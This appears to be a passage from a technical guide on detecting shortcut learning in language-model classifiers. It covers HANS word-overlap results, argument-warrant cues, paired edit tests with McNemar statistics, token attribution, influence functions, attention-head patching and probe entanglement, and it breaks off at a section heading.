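*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, the best-known template test, to check whether NLI models rely on word overlap. The table lists the three heuristics it tests for, each a special case of the one above it. The last two columns give BERT's accuracy after fine-tuning on MultiNLI.

| Heuristic | What it assumes the premise entails | Pair on which it fails | Accuracy where the heuristic is right (%) | Accuracy where it is wrong (%) |
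|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any hypothesis made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98 | 16 |

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that go together in either order, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just because it was implausible. They used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI in the relevant constructions. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so they counted predictions of "neutral" or "contradiction"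 as non-entailment.

BERT scored 84% on the MultiNLI test set. On HANS, it averaged 12% where the heuristics fail, far below the 50% that guessing would give. The results for individual templates vary widely:

| Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) | BERT's accuracy on this template (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0 |
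| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 39 |
| The managers near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. | 6 |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | 50 |
| Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. | The doctors resigned. | 0 |

The last two rows suggest that BERT had learned something about clauses introduced by "unless" and similar words, but had not learned that these clauses also make the main clause conditional. An overall score would have hidden this difference. The researchers also tested a model with no information about word order, which scored between 1% and 3% where the heuristics fail. BERT's 16% on lexical overlap is poor, but suggests that it made some use of word order.

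Training on MultiNLI does little to discourage the overlap heuristic. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can classify those correctly by using negation as a second cue, which leaves 128 of the 392,702 training pairs as evidence against the heuristic.

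The difficulty of the sentences doesn't explain the result. Crowd workers scored 76% on a sample, and three linguists scored 97%. The crowd figure is somewhat inflated because it excludes 105 of the 200 participants, who had failed simple control questions. But the remaining workers did about equally well on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%), whereas almost all of BERT's errors were non-entailment examples labeled as entailment, as expected if it relied on word overlap.

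### Argument comprehension and the word "not"

In the same year, Niven and Kao used a different construction to test BERT on arguments. The items came from *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), a dataset of 1,970 short arguments. Each item has a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants, which are statements that could connect the reason to a conclusion. The reason supports the claim when combined with the correct warrant, but supports the opposite when combined with the other.

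In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

Untrained people choose the correct warrant about 80% of the time. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, trained BERT 20 times with different random seeds. The best run scored 77% and the median was 71%. These scores seemed too high for a model with 1,210 training examples and no obvious source for the background knowledge the arguments require.

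They looked for cues in the warrants using two quantities. A word's coverage is the share of items in which it appears in exactly one of the two warrants. Its productivity is the share of those items in which the warrant with the word is correct. For "not", coverage was 64% and productivity 61% over the whole dataset. Choosing the warrant with "not", and guessing when the word doesn't distinguish them, would therefore score

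0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.50 = 0.57.

In the test set, coverage was 77% but productivity was only 52%, so the same rule would score just under 52%. The word "not" alone can't explain a score of 77%. Niven and Kao also found weaker cues in words such as "is", "do" and "are".

They then trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the claim or the reason. Its best run scored 71%. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. Because 71, 4 and 2 add up to the original 77%, they concluded that cues accounted for the whole score. This sum is weak evidence because it uses only the best of 20 runs in each setting. The median fell from 67.5% with the warrants alone to 57.4% when the reason was added and 50.3% when the claim was added.

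The researchers made the test much stronger by adding a mirrored version of each item, with the claim negated and the other warrant marked as correct. In the example, the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", and the correct warrant is now that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each warrant is correct in one version and incorrect in the other, so any rule that ignores the claim gets exactly one version of each item right and scores 50%, whichever words it uses.

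BERT trained on the original data had a median accuracy of 50.5% on the mirrored test set, and its best score was 53.3%. Niven and Kao concluded that it had learned nothing about argument comprehension. The result shows that BERT's choice of warrant did not properly depend on the claim, but a model that partly understood arguments and handled negated claims poorly might do equally badly.

Mirroring also leaves some cues in place. When the researchers added mirrored items to the training data, models scored above chance. The researchers attribute this to patterns that link words in the claim to words in the warrant. A model can detect these patterns only if it sees both parts of the input, as with the matching colours in Feng and colleagues' artificial data.

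### Overlap tests on later models

Newer models do better than BERT on HANS, but fine-tuning on MultiNLI can still leave them below chance when word overlap suggests the wrong answer. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MultiNLI. The table compares their results with BERT's from 2019, averaged over the three heuristics.

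| Model | MultiNLI (%) | HANS, heuristic right (%) | HANS, heuristic wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84 | 97 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.0 | 99.9 | 39.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.8 | 99.2 | 45.1 |

Llama and Qwen are both nearly perfect on one half of HANS and worse than guessing on the other, a split that their overall scores of 70% and 72% would not show. RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller model, reached 92.4% on misleading pairs in experiments by Bandel and colleagues. They trained it for longer and on far more data, which probably explains much of the difference. At the rate McCoy and colleagues counted, a random sample of 10,000 MultiNLI pairs would contain only about seven that contradict the overlap heuristic.

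*Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) deliberately strengthens the cue. Singh reduced MultiNLI to entailment and non-entailment and split the pairs at the median word overlap. In the most biased training set, 99% of the pairs had the label that their overlap suggested. A one-billion-parameter Llama model then scored 95.8% on a test set where overlap always gave the right answer and 81.1% on a balanced one. Gemma 3 1B scored 93.7% and 82.3% on the same test sets.

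The balanced set makes the effect look smaller than it is, because overlap still gives the right answer for about half of it. If the models do as well on that half as on the fully aligned test set, Llama's accuracy on the conflicting half is about 66% (2 × 81.1 − 95.8), and Gemma's is about 71%. Results for the conflicting inputs should therefore be reported separately, as they are in HANS. These 1B models seem to do better on conflicting pairs than the larger models do on HANS, but "high overlap" here only means above the median, whereas in HANS the premise contains every word of the hypothesis.

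Prompted models vary even more. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, gave GPT-4 the HANS pairs with instructions and no examples. On pairs where the heuristics give the wrong answer, it scored 100% for lexical overlap, 73.5% for subsequences and 80% for constituents. Llama 2 13B scored 42.2%, 6% and 0.8% on the same three categories. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, also found large differences between prompted models on tests of syntax. The pretraining data and the method of supervision explained more of these differences than model size did. These models are older or far smaller than the strongest models of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how the newer models would do.

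*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models mostly did better on NLI pairs with metaphors when the premise and hypothesis shared more words. Pairs with less overlap also tended to have longer sentences, so the comparison does not show whether overlap caused the difference. Separating the two effects requires editing the pairs to change overlap or sentence length while keeping the other fixed.

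### Measuring the effect of an edit

Suppose a company has a classifier that separates complaints from other customer messages. Many complaints in the training data begin "Dear Manager", and the developer suspects that the classifier relies on this greeting. She takes 200 messages that the classifier correctly labels as non-complaints and makes two copies of each, adding "Dear Manager" to one and "Dear Colleague" to the other as a matched control.

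The flip rate is the share of texts whose predicted label changes after an edit. The table shows how many of the 200 messages flip under each edit.

| | Flips with the control | Does not flip with the control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips with the cue | 3 | 43 | 46 |
| Does not flip with the cue | 3 | 151 | 154 |
| Total | 6 | 194 | 200 |

The answer flips on 46 of 200 inputs (23%) with the cue and 6 of 200 (3%) with the control, a net effect of 20 percentage points. The control's 3% shows how often any new greeting changes the answer. With a prompted model, it also includes flips that would occur if the developer reran the same text.

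Both edits apply to the same messages, so the significance test should be a paired one. McNemar's test uses only the messages on which the two edits had different outcomes, here 43 and 3. If the cue were no more disruptive than the control, each of these 46 messages would be equally likely to fall in either group, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

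p = 2 × [C(46,0) + C(46,1) + C(46,2) + C(46,3)] / 2^46 = 2 × 16,262 / 2^46,

or about 5 in 10 billion. C(46,k) is the number of ways to choose k messages out of 46.

The size of the effect matters more than the p-value. With b messages that flip only with the cue, c that flip only with the control, and n messages in total, the standard error of the net effect is

sqrt(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = sqrt(46 − 8) / 200 = 0.031.

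The 95% interval therefore runs from about 14 to 26 points. If just seven messages had flipped only with the cue and two only with the control, the net effect would have been 2.5 points and p would have been 0.18. A developer who wants to detect effects that small needs more than 200 texts.

The calculation assumes the messages are independent, but a thousand sentences from one template are closer to one test repeated many times, so the number of templates matters as well as the number of sentences. Testing many cues also calls for a Bonferroni correction, as in the word scan.

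### Changes that do not flip the label

The flip rate depends on how many texts were already close to the decision boundary. Suppose an edit lowers one text's probability of being an ordinary message from 0.97 to 0.80, and another's from 0.55 to 0.45. Only the second prediction flips, even though the first text moved further in log-odds (2.09, compared with 0.40).

The mean change in log-odds captures both. The developer should compute it for the cue and for the control, then subtract the control's value from the cue's. She can compare the result with λ, the shift predicted from the training counts. But this measure requires the model's probabilities, which some prompted models don't provide. Changes with no practical effect among very confident predictions can also produce a large mean, so it makes sense to report the flip rate too.

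A signed average can hide changes in opposite directions. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) tested probes that score the service in restaurant reviews by editing only the opinion of the food. When food and service opinions were uncorrelated in the training data, the median signed shift was 7% of the gap between the average scores for good and bad service. The median absolute shift was larger, at 25%, because some edits raised the service score and others lowered it.

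Klein's controls replaced neutral words with synonyms and produced a median absolute shift of 6%. They changed less text than the rewritten opinions of food did, which may explain part of the difference between 25% and 6%.

The effect became consistent when the opinions of food and service agreed in 90% of the training reviews. The food edits then moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between classes, depending on the probe, among Qwen2.5-7B probes with nearly the same AUROC. A developer choosing between these probes by in-distribution AUROC would not have noticed the difference.

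### Automated edits and what they can miss

Ravuru and Srivastava automated the whole test. A language model proposes surface patterns and writes a short program to detect each one. The researchers keep only the patterns that correlate with a label in both of two separate parts of the data. GPT-4o then edits texts to remove the pattern, the program confirms that it is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges whether the correct label has stayed the same. A paired t-test checks whether the edits lower the classifier's probability for the label correlated with the pattern.

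For MultiNLI, the method selected ten patterns, including three forms of word overlap and negation in the hypothesis. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern pairs "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. It multiplied the odds of its associated label by ten in the data, but the test did not show that either model relied on it. Ranking cues by correlation alone would have put this pattern near the top.

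The t-test compares the average change with zero instead of with the change from a control edit, so some of the measured change may come from rewording in general. The edits also often removed several patterns at once, so the result is an upper limit on each pattern's own effect, as Ravuru and Srivastava note.

In their sentiment experiment, they used the same method on two sets of film reviews and found no reliance on any of the 13 word patterns it could test. They treat this as the correct outcome because sentiment words are part of what the task measures. But an edit that removes a word like "dreadful" and keeps the review negative will usually put another negative word in its place. A classifier that only adds up positive and negative words would then keep its answer, so the test can't rule out a bag-of-words rule.

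### Edits that change the correct answer

An edit meant to preserve the correct label sometimes changes it, and a good classifier should then change its prediction. When Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the original label. If 6% of the 200 "Dear Manager" edits had somehow turned ordinary messages into complaints, 12 of the flips could be correct, which would reduce the net effect from 20 points to 14.

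Klein had two language models judge each pair without telling them which version was edited. For most of the datasets, an edit was accepted only if both models judged that the intended property had changed and the target had not. They accepted 93% of the edits that changed the subject's gender in short biographies, but only 58% of those that added or removed a negation in product reviews and 41% of the human-written edits to restaurant reviews. Some of these rejections may be mistakes, since agreement between the two models was only poor to moderate.

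Filtering did not remove all the faulty edits. In a further check, two language models rated 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits as broken or as changing the opinion, its strength or a fact. Negation is particularly difficult to edit because the obvious replacement is often stronger than the original, as when "not good" becomes "bad". A person should therefore read a random sample of the edits, especially those that flipped the prediction. The sample should also include edits that left the prediction unchanged, because discarding faulty edits only among the flips would bias the result downwards.

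### Errors with other causes

Strange wording can lower accuracy whether or not it contains the cue. Yuan and colleagues added phrases that are always true, such as "and green is not red", to the ends of MultiNLI hypotheses, which left the correct labels unchanged. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. This looks like strong evidence that GPT-4 relies on negation, but the strange wording could also have caused some of the drop.

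However, the same researchers also inserted phrases without negation, such as "red is red", five times in a row at different positions. GPT-4 then scored 67.4%, so up to 18 of the 31 points may have come from the odd wording. These insertions are a poor match because they were longer and in different places. A proper control would add "and red is red" once, at the end of the same hypotheses. Recording which wrong label the model chose would also help, since reliance on negation should produce extra contradiction predictions in particular.

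A model may also fail because it lacks the knowledge or ability that the item requires. To solve the Google example, it has to know that Google is a search engine and how redirects affect a user's choice. Scores on ordinary inputs help identify such cases. When Yuan and colleagues gave ChatGLM3-6B three examples in the prompt, it scored 100% on every part of HANS where the answer is entailment and 0% on every other part. A model that relied on word overlap would get the same scores. But ChatGLM3-6B scored only 35.6% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, where guessing gives 33%, so it probably labelled nearly every pair as entailment, whether or not the words overlapped.

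Pairs with the same vocabulary but without the conflict are a further control. If a model classifies "The actor paid the judge" correctly when the premise describes the same event in other words, and fails only when the word overlap is misleading, missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the failure.

### Passing after training on the same templates

A model can also pass such a test while still using the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new sentences from the HANS templates to BERT's training data, about 8% of the size of MultiNLI. BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on all six parts of HANS. To find out whether it had learned a general rule, they repeated the training without some of the templates and tested BERT on the ones they had left out.

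| Template left out of training | Correct label | BERT's accuracy on it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. / The artist mentioned the senators. | Not entailed | 100 |
| Probably the artists saw the authors. / The artists saw the authors. | Not entailed | 84 |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. / The presidents saw the tourists. | Not entailed | 8 |
| The senators were helped by the managers. / The senators helped the managers. | Not entailed | 0 |
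| The authors were supported by the tourists. / The tourists supported the authors. | Entailed | 0 |

The last two rows suggest that BERT had learned a new shortcut. When all the passive premises in the training data had the same label, BERT also gave that label to the passive pairs left out of training. Its accuracy on the conjunctions in the third row was 8%, down from 39% before any HANS sentences were added.

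Some of the improvement carried over to sentences that compare two things, such as which of two animals is nastier, even though HANS has no template for them. Training on HANS sentences raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% on short pairs where overlap misleads, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

Anyone who trains on templates should therefore hold out whole templates for testing, not just unused sentences from the training templates, and include both labels for each construction. A second test with different vocabulary and sentence structure is also necessary. HANS has been public since 2019, so a recent model may have been trained on its sentences, and a high score on newly written conflicting inputs is safer evidence than a high score on HANS.

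## Looking inside the model for reliance on tokens

Edit tests can only check a cue that someone already suspects. The developer who added "Dear Manager" to 200 messages had guessed that the greeting mattered. An automated search can supply guesses, but Ravuru and Srivastava's method considers only patterns that fit in a one-line program. They note that it misses topic, style and other cues that depend on meaning. An edit can also change more than the cue, so it may be unclear what caused the model's answer to change.

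Looking inside the model can suggest cues that nobody thought of. It can also help show that a cue causes the decision, but only if the analyst changes something in the model and observes the output. Finding information about a cue in the activations does not show that the model uses that information.

### Scoring each token's contribution

Input attribution gives each token in a text a score for its contribution to the prediction. In logistic regression on word counts, a word's contribution to the log-odds is simply its weight times its count. In a neural network, the effect of one token depends on the others, so there is no single correct way to divide up the output. Four common methods do it differently:

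- The gradient measures how fast the output changes as a token's embedding changes. It is a vector of hundreds of numbers, which the analyst reduces to one score, usually its length (the L2 norm) or its mean.
- Gradient times input is the dot product of the gradient and the token's embedding.
- Integrated gradients average the gradient over many points between an empty baseline and the real text, then multiply it by the difference between the two embeddings.
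- LIME hides random subsets of the tokens, records the model's predictions, and fits a linear model that predicts them from which tokens were visible.

These methods can give opposite results. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which the token "eastwood" gets the highest score from the gradient's length, a middling score from integrated gradients, and the lowest score from both gradient times input and LIME. A developer checking whether actors' names affect the classifier could find support for either answer, depending on the method.

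### Testing the scores on planted cues

To find out which scores to trust, Bastings and colleagues trained models that relied on a known cue. They took two sentiment datasets and one of toxic comments, and enlarged each by 20% with copies of its own texts. They inserted new tokens into the copies and set the labels according to those tokens. The cue took one of three forms:

- A single token determines the label.
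- A token determines the label only if a certain other token is also present.
- Two tokens determine the label by their order.

For the two-token cues, they also put only one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that neither token was enough by itself to determine the label.

They then checked that the models had learned the cue. On test texts whose labels depended only on the planted tokens, the models scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. A good attribution method should therefore rank the planted tokens first on these texts.

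The table shows precision, the share of the cue's k tokens that appear in the top k, averaged over the three datasets. LSTMs are an older type of network that reads text one token at a time.

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
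| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Gradient length works best for BERT and worst for the LSTM, so a method that works on one architecture may fail on another. A method that finds single tokens may also fail to find pairs. A precision of 0.5 on a pair can mean that the method always finds one token and misses the other. On the toxicity data, an analyst using gradient length on the LSTM would have to go an average of 26 tokens down the ranking to find both parts of the context-dependent cue.

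Small changes to these methods can also affect their results. Taking the mean of BERT's gradient instead of its length reduced precision to between 0.34 and 0.46, probably because positive and negative components cancel out. For example, a gradient of (3, −3, 0.1) has a length of 4.2 but a mean of only 0.03. For integrated gradients on BERT, changing the baseline made a large difference, but increasing the steps from 100 to 1,000 made almost none.

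The planted cues were easier to find than most real ones because they used tokens that occurred nowhere else and predicted the label perfectly. The results also come from a single training run per model. Newer models may behave differently. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), every established attribution method tested on Llama-3.1-8B did much worse on film reviews, where many tokens carry the sentiment, than on tasks with more concentrated evidence.

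When researchers don't know which cue a model relies on, they often judge attributions by removing the tokens with high or low scores and measuring how the output changes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that in some versions of this test, a method can do better simply because its scores lead the test to keep more of the text. Comparisons should therefore keep the same amount of text for every method.

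Even accurate scores for individual tokens don't show how the model combines them. Highlighting both tokens of an ordered pair doesn't show that their order matters. In HANS, where the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, highlighting single words can't show that the model relies on the overlap.

### Tracing a prediction to training examples

Another approach looks for the training examples that led to a prediction. If they share a pattern, the model may have learned that pattern from them. Influence functions estimate what would happen to a prediction if one training example counted for slightly more, without retraining the model:

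influence = ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train).

∇L(train) is the gradient of the training example's loss with respect to the model's weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and multiplying the gradient by its inverse estimates how far the weights would move. Multiplying by ∇L(test) converts that movement into a change in the loss on the test input, measured against the label the model predicted. A positive influence means the training example supports the prediction.

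Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, checked influence-function estimates by retraining BERT. Removing the 10% of training examples that most supported an NLI prediction lowered the model's confidence by 11.6% on average, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.1%. For sentiment, confidence fell by 6.0% after removing the most supportive examples and by 1.7% after removing random ones.

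BERT correctly classified a HANS pair in which "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager." None of the training examples that most supported this prediction contained a passive sentence. One had an identical premise and hypothesis, and another paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price." BERT may have reached the right answer through word overlap, and neither its accuracy on this pair nor highlighting single words would show this.

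Across all their HANS pairs, training examples with high overlap were especially common among the most influential ones. This was equally true when BERT predicted non-entailment, so overlap apparently still affected those predictions. When the researchers added "not" to the hypothesis, the link between overlap and influence weakened sharply, and examples with negation became more influential.

The link was also about five times weaker for ordinary MultiNLI pairs than for HANS pairs. Han and colleagues conclude that BERT relies less on overlap in natural text. However, every HANS pair has complete overlap, so the training examples that resemble it tend to have high overlap too. They acknowledge that finding a cue in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model used it.

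Influence functions are also slow. With 10,000 training examples and most of BERT's layers frozen, one test input took about ten minutes on a 2020-era graphics card, so 1,000 inputs would have taken about a week. Later methods use faster approximations. *Traceprop* (2026) describes one such method, TRAK, which compresses the gradients by random projection. Several studies cited in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) also found influence functions unstable and inaccurate on larger networks.

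In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) highlighted tokens within influential training examples. They tested this on film reviews that contain a numerical rating such as "8/10". Reversing the rating changed BERT's prediction for 34% of the test reviews, so the model used the rating. They then counted how often a number from 1 to 10 appeared among each method's top five tokens. A number appeared for 64% of the reviews with gradients, 78% with integrated gradients, and between 48% and 99% with the methods that combine feature and instance attribution.

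The best of these methods ranked training reviews by how close their representations were to the test review's, without using influence functions. It then trained a bag-of-words classifier to distinguish the closest reviews from the most distant, and took the words with the largest weights as candidate cues. But every test review contained a rating, and the method can only find a cue that appears in the validation texts. The last step of Pezeshkpour and colleagues' procedure is therefore still an edit test on each candidate.

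### Attention heads that settle the label early

Attributions and influential examples point to a cue without showing how the model processes it. For that, an analyst has to look at the model's components, such as its attention heads. In each layer of a transformer, the type of network behind BERT and GPT-2, several heads move information between tokens. For token i, a head gives every token j it can see a weight a(i, j), with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs

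Σⱼ a(i, j) vⱼ,

where vⱼ is a vector computed from token j's current activations. Some heads specialise. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) cites an analysis of BERT in which particular heads linked verbs to their direct objects or nouns to their determiners, with an accuracy above 75%.

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used path patching to look for attention heads in GPT-2 that act on a cue. The cues were actors' names, which they inserted into film reviews so that the names correlated with particular labels. Path patching runs the model on two versions of a text, copies one component's activations from one run into the other along a chosen route, and measures how the output changes. If copying a single head's output moves the prediction towards the other version's label, that head carries part of the cue's effect.

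They found specific attention heads that attended to the names and pushed the model towards a label. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activations at a name cannot reflect anything later in the review. The heads can therefore push the model towards a label before it has processed the rest of the text.

Researchers can also use these heads to score tokens. Because a head's output is a sum over tokens, its effect on the log-odds can be split by token. Suppose a head gives a name a weight of 0.6, and the name's vector would add 3 to the log-odds of a positive review at full weight. The other tokens share the remaining 0.4, and their vectors would subtract 0.5 on average. The name then contributes 1.8 and the other tokens contribute −0.2. Eshuijs and colleagues' method, Head-based Token Attribution, traces the heads' intermediate decisions back to the input. However, activations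 at a token also contain information from earlier tokens, so a high score at a name is not always due to the name alone.

The researchers then switched off those attention heads, which reduced the effect of the shortcut. This is stronger evidence than highlighting tokens, because it changes how the model processes the cue without changing the review. However, the experiment covered only one type of cue, and other heads may take over when some are switched off.

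Such redundancy makes a small effect hard to interpret. In *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026), switching off the six heads that contributed most to a classifier's correct positive predictions lowered its F1 score by only 0.014, to 0.898. The classifier found 257 fewer true positives but got 50 more negatives right, so part of the effect was a general shift towards negative answers. A large effect needs a control, since removing any part of a network may do damage. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) provides one by switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads. When testing for a shortcut, the analyst should also check that accuracy stays about the same on texts without the cue.

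### Sentences that share words but not meaning

The methods above examine one classifier's predictions. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, instead tested whether language models generally represent sentences as similar because they share words. Their test uses triplets like this one:

- Sentence: "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes"
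- Paraphrase: "Individuals are positioned close to a table with open pizza boxes."
- Distractor: "People standing near a table with closed pizza boxes."

For each layer, they turned each text into a single vector, either by averaging the activations of all its tokens or by taking those of the last token. They scaled the vectors to length 1 and measured the distances between them. A triplet counts as a success if the sentence and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor:

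success rate = share of triplets where d(sentence, paraphrase) < min{d(sentence, distractor), d(paraphrase, distractor)}.

If the distances were random, the rate would be about one in three, because each of the three pairs would be equally likely to be the closest.

They tested pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, along with two embedding models, which are trained further to place texts with similar meanings close together. One set of triplets came from 5,000 factual statements, with distractors that name a different person or thing. The other had 4,752 image captions with changed objects, attributes or relations.

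Shared words misled the models at every depth, though less so in the later layers. Instruction tuning made little difference in the first half of the network and helped more in the second. The embedding models were almost perfect on the factual statements but did poorly on captions when only an attribute or a relation changed, such as a motorcycle parked outside a building instead of inside it. They may have learned to compare the main things mentioned in each sentence, which is enough for the factual statements.

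The failures do not simply increase with the amount of information about words in a layer. Rizwan and colleagues trained probes to identify each token from its activations. The probes did worst in the middle layers, where the models also confused paraphrases with distractors most often. In separate tests, these layers also represented meaning poorly, so some failures may come from a weak representation of meaning rather than a strong representation of words.

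The results matter directly for systems that compare texts by distance, such as search engines and nearest-neighbour classifiers. The researchers showed this with BERTScore, which rates a summary by comparing its activations with those of a reference text. For 64% of documents, BERTScore scored a distractor full of the right words at least as high as the correct summary.

Triplet results are much less informative about a classifier with trained weights, because distance counts every difference between two vectors, while a classifier can ignore differences that don't matter for its task. Suppose one direction in the activations records whether the boxes are open, and all the others record wording. If the distractor differs from the sentence by 1 in the first direction and the paraphrase differs by 3 in the others, the distractor is closer and the triplet fails. A classifier that uses only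 the first direction would still get all three texts right. So a low success rate is a reason to test whether a classifier relies on shared words, but it isn't evidence that the classifier does.

### The angle between a task probe and a cue probe

Singh proposed a measure that concerns a particular classifier and cue. He trained one probe on the model's activations to predict the label and another to predict whether the cue was present. If w₁ and w₂ are the probes' weight vectors, their entanglement is

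|w₁ · w₂| / (|w₁| |w₂|).

This measure is the absolute cosine of the angle between the cue's direction and the label's direction. It is 0 if the directions are perpendicular and 1 if they lie along the same line. The idea is that a model can represent a cue harmlessly in a separate direction, but will probably rely on it if the cue and the label share a direction. This measure differs from the size of a feature's activation shift, which predicted what probes learn.

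The small study used two models with one billion parameters, and 2,000 training texts for sentiment and 10,000 for NLI. The three cues were capital letters, a prefix such as "Speaker 1:", and word overlap. The table shows the results when 99% of the training texts followed the cue. The gap is the accuracy on texts where the cue gives the right answer minus the accuracy on texts where it is absent or uninformative.

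| Cue | Model | Accuracy gap (points) | Entanglement in deep layers during training (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | Llama 3.2 1B | 51 | 0.26 to 0.28 |
| Capital letters | Gemma 3 1B | 39 | 0.31 to 0.34 |
| Speaker prefix | Llama 3.2 1B | 30 | 0.09 to 0.15 |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma 3 1B | 15 | 0.08 to 0.14 |
| Word overlap | Llama 3.2 1B | 15 | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| Word overlap | Gemma 3 1B | 14 | 0.06 to 0.11 |

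Capital letters have the largest gaps and the highest entanglement, as Singh's account predicts. The other rows fit less well. In Llama, the speaker prefix and word overlap have about the same entanglement, but the prefix's gap is twice as large. With capital letters, Gemma has more entanglement than Llama but a smaller gap. In separate runs with 10,000 training texts, Llama still lost 14 points because of the speaker prefix, although the prefix's final entanglement was only 0.007. A cue with low entanglement can therefore still be harmful.

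The probes add further uncertainty. For the sentiment tasks, Singh had only 100 texts to train and test them, while the activations have more than 1,000 dimensions. Many directions will separate so few texts, so the angle depends on which one the training finds. The main results also come from a single random seed, and the plots meant to show other seeds are labeled "illustrative". A direct check would be to remove the cue's direction from the activations and see whether the classifier's answers change.

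### Choosing a method

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Cues it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | Model weights | One forward and one backward pass per text | Single tokens and the parts of short combinations |
| LIME | Predicted probabilities | 1,000 to 3,000 predictions per text | The same, but less reliably for combinations |
| Influential training examples | Weights and training data | About ten minutes per text in the 2020 experiment, much less when ranking by similarity | Tokens, and patterns such as word overlap |
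| Attention heads | Weights, activations and pairs of texts that differ in a known cue | One search for the heads, then one pass per text | Cues that pass through a few heads |
| Triplet test | Sentence vectors | One pass per sentence, plus writing the triplets | A general effect of shared words, not a specific cue |
| Probe entanglement | Activations and labels for the suspected cue | Two small probes per layer | Only the suspected cue |

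If a developer has a fine-tuned model like BERT and doesn't suspect a particular cue, they can start with gradient lengths, which take little compute. The developer can compute them for a few hundred validation texts and list the tokens that most often rank near the top. The texts should include some that the classifier gets wrong, because a cue is easier to recognise where it leads to an error. If the list contains only ordinary words but accuracy still drops on data from another source, the cue may be a relation between words, which influential training examples are more likely to reveal.

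Every candidate then needs an edit test with a matched control. Searching for attention heads is worth the extra work mainly when the developer wants to switch the shortcut off without retraining or must show which part of the model produces it. Someone who can only query a model and see its probabilities is limited to LIME and edits.

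## Shortcuts in prompted and reasoning models

A developer who prompts a model has no task-specific training set in which to count words, and often has no access to the model's weights. The model can still follow a cue from any of three sources, each of which needs its own test. Pretraining and the company's later training link some words and sentence patterns to certain answers. The labelled examples in the prompt may have a pattern of their own. The input may also contain a hint, such as a user's guess at the answer.

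| Source of the cue | Test | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and later training | Give no examples. Change the cue in the input but not the correct answer, and compare with a matched control. | The answer moves with the cue, although nothing in the prompt links them. |
| Examples in the prompt | Put the cue in one label's examples, then in the other's, and keep the test text the same. | The prediction follows the cue to its new label. |
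| A hint in the input | Ask the same question many times without a hint, and many times with one. | The hinted answer gains more probability than the hint is worth as evidence. |

In the second test, if the model still predicts the old label after the swap, this suggests that the link existed before the model processed any examples.

### Cues in the prompt's examples

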